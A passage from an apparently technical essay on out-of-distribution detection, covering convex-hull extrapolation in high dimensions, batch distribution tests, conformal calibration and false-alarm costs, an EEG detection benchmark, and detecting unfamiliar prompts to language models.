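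Other assumptions can replace the gap. If the supports are separate and either density is smooth to a known degree, detection is again learnable. It is also learnable, in the relaxed sense, if the familiar distribution has a density and its support is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Then the algorithm accepts any input inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training examples. The hull lies within the familiar region, so this rule never misses a foreign input either.

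### New inputs almost always fall outside the convex hull

The convex hull is also the usual definition of the "training region" when people say that a model interpolates inside that region and extrapolates outside it. For Old Faithful, the hull is the interval from 1.67 to 4.93 minutes, and nearly every new eruption will fall inside it. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) showed that this does not carry over to many dimensions.

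They cite a theorem about points scattered uniformly in a ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of $N$ others tends to 1 if $N$ is above

$$\frac{2^{d/2}}{d}$$

and to 0 if it is below. This threshold is about $10^{13}$ in 100 dimensions and $10^{459}$ in 3,072.

Suppose a million training examples and one new point are drawn from a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions. The new point lies about 10 from the origin. Along the direction from the origin to that point, the training examples follow a one-dimensional standard normal distribution, and the farthest of them reaches only about 4.9. No weighted average of the examples reaches farther, so the new point is outside their convex hull.

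Low intrinsic dimension doesn't prevent new points from falling outside the convex hull of the training data. A new point on a circle is never inside the hull of other points on the circle, however many there are. The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat space that contains the data. Balestriero and colleagues also tested features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using randomly chosen subsets of its 512 features. With ten features, 92 per cent of CIFAR test images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 20 features, 21 per cent did, and with 30, practically none did. They conclude that deployed models are always extrapolating, and that extrapolation in this sense does not indicate poor performance.

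A detector based on the hull would therefore flag nearly every ordinary photograph. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes the same problem for models of atoms and molecules.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometry but disputes the conclusion. He used a second network to compress the 128 features in the last hidden layer of several small classifiers. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and most test images in this compressed space fell inside the hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues had warned that compression can create such results. Each corner of a high-dimensional cube lies outside the hull of the others, but this was no longer true after they reduced the corners to two dimensions.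 Hull membership evidently depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does, so I don't think either result settles whether networks extrapolate.

Bonnasse-Gahot's other objection is more useful for building a detector: closeness to training examples predicted a classifier's correctness better than hull membership did. A point can be inside the hull but far from every example, like an eruption in the gap, or just outside the hull but close to many examples. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise found that test images lie outside the hull by a significant but limited amount.

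*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) distinguishes a more extreme case, in which an input lies outside even the smallest flat space containing the training data. One example is a handwritten digit with a mark in a corner that is blank in every training image. In such cases, the training data do not vary at all in the direction that takes the input out of that space.

A model's answers outside the training region can sometimes be guaranteed without a detector. *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves error bounds that hold for every test distribution within a specified larger region, even one with all its probability outside the training support. The bounds assume that the function to be learned is very smooth, which may be reasonable for some physical systems but is hard to justify for a function that separates cats from dogs.

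### Judging a batch instead of a single input

An operator who can wait for many inputs has the easier problem of testing whether their distribution has changed. Suppose familiar inputs have $d$ binary features and all $2^d$ combinations are equally likely. For a fixed accuracy, testing whether a new batch also comes from this uniform distribution takes on the order of $2^{d/2}$ samples, while learning an unknown distribution takes on the order of $2^d$.

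Counting identical pairs reduces the number of samples needed. A batch of $n$ inputs contains about $n^2/2$ pairs, and under the uniform distribution each pair is identical with probability $2^{-d}$, so identical pairs begin to appear when $n$ is about $2^{d/2}$. If the inputs came from only half the settings, identical pairs would be twice as common, and a modest multiple of $2^{d/2}$ samples would be enough to detect this. With far fewer samples, there are usually no identical pairs, and a sample from a random half of the settings looks just like one from all of them.

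For 100 features, testing takes about $10^{15}$ samples and learning takes about $10^{30}$. A service that receives a million inputs a day would need almost three million years to collect enough samples for testing alone.

Batches are much more useful when the change affects a score that the operator already computes. Suppose foreign inputs score higher than familiar ones by just 0.2 standard deviations on average. The AUROC for single inputs is 0.556, and a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate catches fewer than 2 per cent of the foreign ones. But a detector that tests the average score of a batch of 400 catches 95 per cent of foreign batches at the same false alarm rate. A batch of 400 is enough only if every input in it is foreign. If only 1 per cent are, the average moves a hundredth as far, and the same detection rate requires a batch of about four million inputs.

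Conformal calibration also works for batches. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) applies it to pretrained networks that make predictions for tables of data. The method computes a disagreement statistic for a new batch and ranks it against the same statistic for familiar batches. With 99 familiar batches, flagging the new batch if it ranks among the five most extreme of the 100 gives a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. However, each calibration example is now a whole batch, so 99 batches of 400 require 39,600 familiar inputs.

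In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026) present a test that needs no calibration data. A probabilistic circuit is a model that builds a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones, so many of its properties can be calculated exactly. Each node gives the probability of some subset of an input's features. The test averages these probabilities over a batch of inputs and compares them with the averages the circuit implies. They report better detection than with likelihood or typicality on tabular data and handwritten digits.

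The test can't detect a change that leaves all those averages the same. Its threshold also comes from the circuit rather than the real distribution of familiar inputs, so if the two differ in those averages, the test will flag a large enough batch of ordinary inputs.

Combining p-values for single inputs into a verdict on a batch requires similar care. Fisher's test, a standard method, assumes that the p-values are independent, but conformal p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues showed that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, a test meant to have a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5 per cent.

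### A million inputs a day

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are foreign. A detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate and a 95 per cent detection rate flags 95 of the foreign inputs and 9,999 ordinary ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes a person one minute to check, checking them all takes about 168 hours a day, enough to occupy 21 people working eight-hour shifts.

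A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more foreign inputs. If the scores of familiar and foreign inputs follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01 per cent raises 100 false alarms a day and catches 60 of the 100 foreign inputs. That may be workable, but the detector in this example has an AUROC of 0.997, far higher than that of most detectors tested on unfamiliar photographs.

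A lower limit on false alarms also requires more calibration data. With 999 familiar inputs for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, and about 1,000 ordinary inputs a day will receive it. A limit of 0.01 per cent requires at least 9,999 calibration inputs, and more to make the false-alarm rate stable.

An operator may prefer to control the share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the average share below a chosen level when it uses conformal p-values. The procedure adjusts the threshold according to how many small p-values there are. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on the share that hold at every threshold at once. Neither method makes foreign inputs easier to recognise, so if their scores overlap too much with those of familiar inputs, controlling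 the share may mean flagging almost nothing.

### A benchmark for brain recordings

Researchers rarely test whether detectors prevent wrong answers. Bomatter and Gouk (2026) ran such a test in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They trained a classifier to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones, using two-second segments of hospital recordings from more than 2,300 people. They then altered test segments to mimic accidental errors, such as using the wrong sampling rate or plugging electrodes into the wrong channels.

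The table shows AUROCs for some of these changes. Signal in the Noise runs a generative model backwards to turn a recording into noise, then checks whether the noise looks like draws from a normal distribution.

| Change to the recording | Maximum softmax | Energy | Likelihood | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 | 0.383 | 0.451 | 0.143 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.989 |
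| Two channels swapped | 0.549 | 0.494 | 0.607 | 0.521 | 0.543 | 0.754 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.526 | 0.391 | 0.823 | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.942 |
| Frequencies below 2 Hz reduced | 0.514 | 0.558 | 0.475 | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.604 |
| Frequencies above 15 Hz reduced | 0.511 | 0.536 | 0.016 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.990 |

The classifier's confidence was almost useless for detecting these changes. Likelihood failed as it does with images, giving smoothed recordings higher densities than ordinary ones. Signal in the Noise performed best throughout on this data set, although Bomatter and Gouk had helped to develop it. On a second data set, density of states was narrowly better at detecting two of the changes.

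They next measured the effect on diagnosis. The classifier was right on 80.5 per cent of ordinary segments, but on only 67.5 per cent when half the segments had the wrong sampling rate. With a target false alarm rate of 1 per cent, Signal in the Noise accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the altered segments, and accuracy on the segments it accepted returned to 80.7 per cent. Rejecting segments on which the classifier was unsure raised accuracy to 83.8 per cent on ordinary segments, but only to 69.3 per cent on the mixture. With both checks, accuracy was 84.1 per cent on both ordinary segments and the mixture, though the system declined to classify 13 per cent of ordinary segments.

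Bomatter and Gouk take this as evidence that unfamiliarity and uncertainty are separate problems that need separate checks, and their results support this. But the benefit depends on how many segments are altered. If 1 per cent were altered instead of half, overall accuracy without any check would fall only from 80.5 to about 80.2 per cent. About 40 per cent of the detector's alarms would then be real, because it flagged 1.5 per cent of ordinary segments. That rate exceeds the 1 per cent target, possibly because segments from one patient resemble each other, which makes a calibration set less informative than its size suggests.

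### Unfamiliar inputs to a language model

It is fairly clear which inputs count as familiar for an EEG classifier, but not for a language model, because its training text is vast and often undisclosed. If "new" means an unseen sequence of tokens, almost every long prompt is new. If it means a topic, language or format missing from the training text, outsiders usually can't check whether a prompt is new.

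The LessWrong post *how 2 tell if ur input is out of distribution given only model weights* asks how to tell, from the model alone, which inputs it "expects". Its author objected that a suggested paper on outlier exposure didn't help because the method requires a data set. A language model offers one answer because it assigns a probability to any text, but this probability has the same weaknesses as the density of an image. A prompt that repeats one word a thousand times soon becomes very predictable, though hardly anyone would send it. A random key of 20 letters and digits lowers a prompt's probability by a factor of about $10^{35}$, even if prompts containing keys are common.

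Developers usually train chat models further on example conversations and then reward good answers. After this training, the model's probabilities reflect how it tends to write and no longer estimate the density of any particular collection of text.

An operator can instead count a prompt as familiar if it resembles the service's own past traffic. It then doesn't matter that the training text is secret, and 999 held-out prompts are enough to calibrate a 1 per cent false alarm rate. The score could be a distance between the model's internal activations on the new prompt and on earlier ones, as with image features. Fitting that score takes more data than calibrating it. If the model has 4,096 activations at the chosen layer, a Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries, which can't be inverted unless it is estimated from more than 4,096 prompts.

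This approach tests only whether a prompt is unusual compared with recent traffic. A prompt can be common in last month's traffic and still be of a kind the model handles badly, or be new to the service but well covered in training. Exchangeability is also doubtful, because one user may send hundreds of similar prompts and a news event can change what users ask about overnight.

### Anomaly detectors and classifiers for named hazards

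If operators know which inputs they are worried about, they can collect examples and train a classifier to recognise them, which in effect estimates the likelihood ratio for that hazard. Suppose familiar inputs are standard normal in 100 dimensions and a known hazard raises the first coordinate by 4. A classifier that learns to check this coordinate catches about 95 per cent of the hazardous inputs at a 1 per cent false alarm rate. A density threshold catches only about 12 per cent at the same rate, because random variation in the other 99 coordinates makes the change hard to detect.

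Suppose a new hazard raises the second coordinate instead. The classifier catches 1 per cent of these inputs, the same as its false alarm rate. The density threshold still catches 12 per cent, as it would for a shift of this size in any direction.

The case for a trained classifier is strongest when the hazard is stable and examples are plentiful. A classifier can also detect hazards that are not unusual. An anomaly detector has no basis for flagging a request for help with a crime if the request uses ordinary language, yet it may flag a harmless poem in a rare dialect. The classifier's weakness, as Choi and colleagues pointed out, is that an adversary may design new anomalies.

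An anomaly detector is more useful than checks for specific faults when nobody has listed the fault, particularly if the fault changes the input as much as a wrong sampling rate changes an EEG. Running both is often sensible, but if each flags 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, together they can flag up to 2 per cent. For a service that receives a million ordinary inputs a day, that is up to 20,000 false alarms a day.
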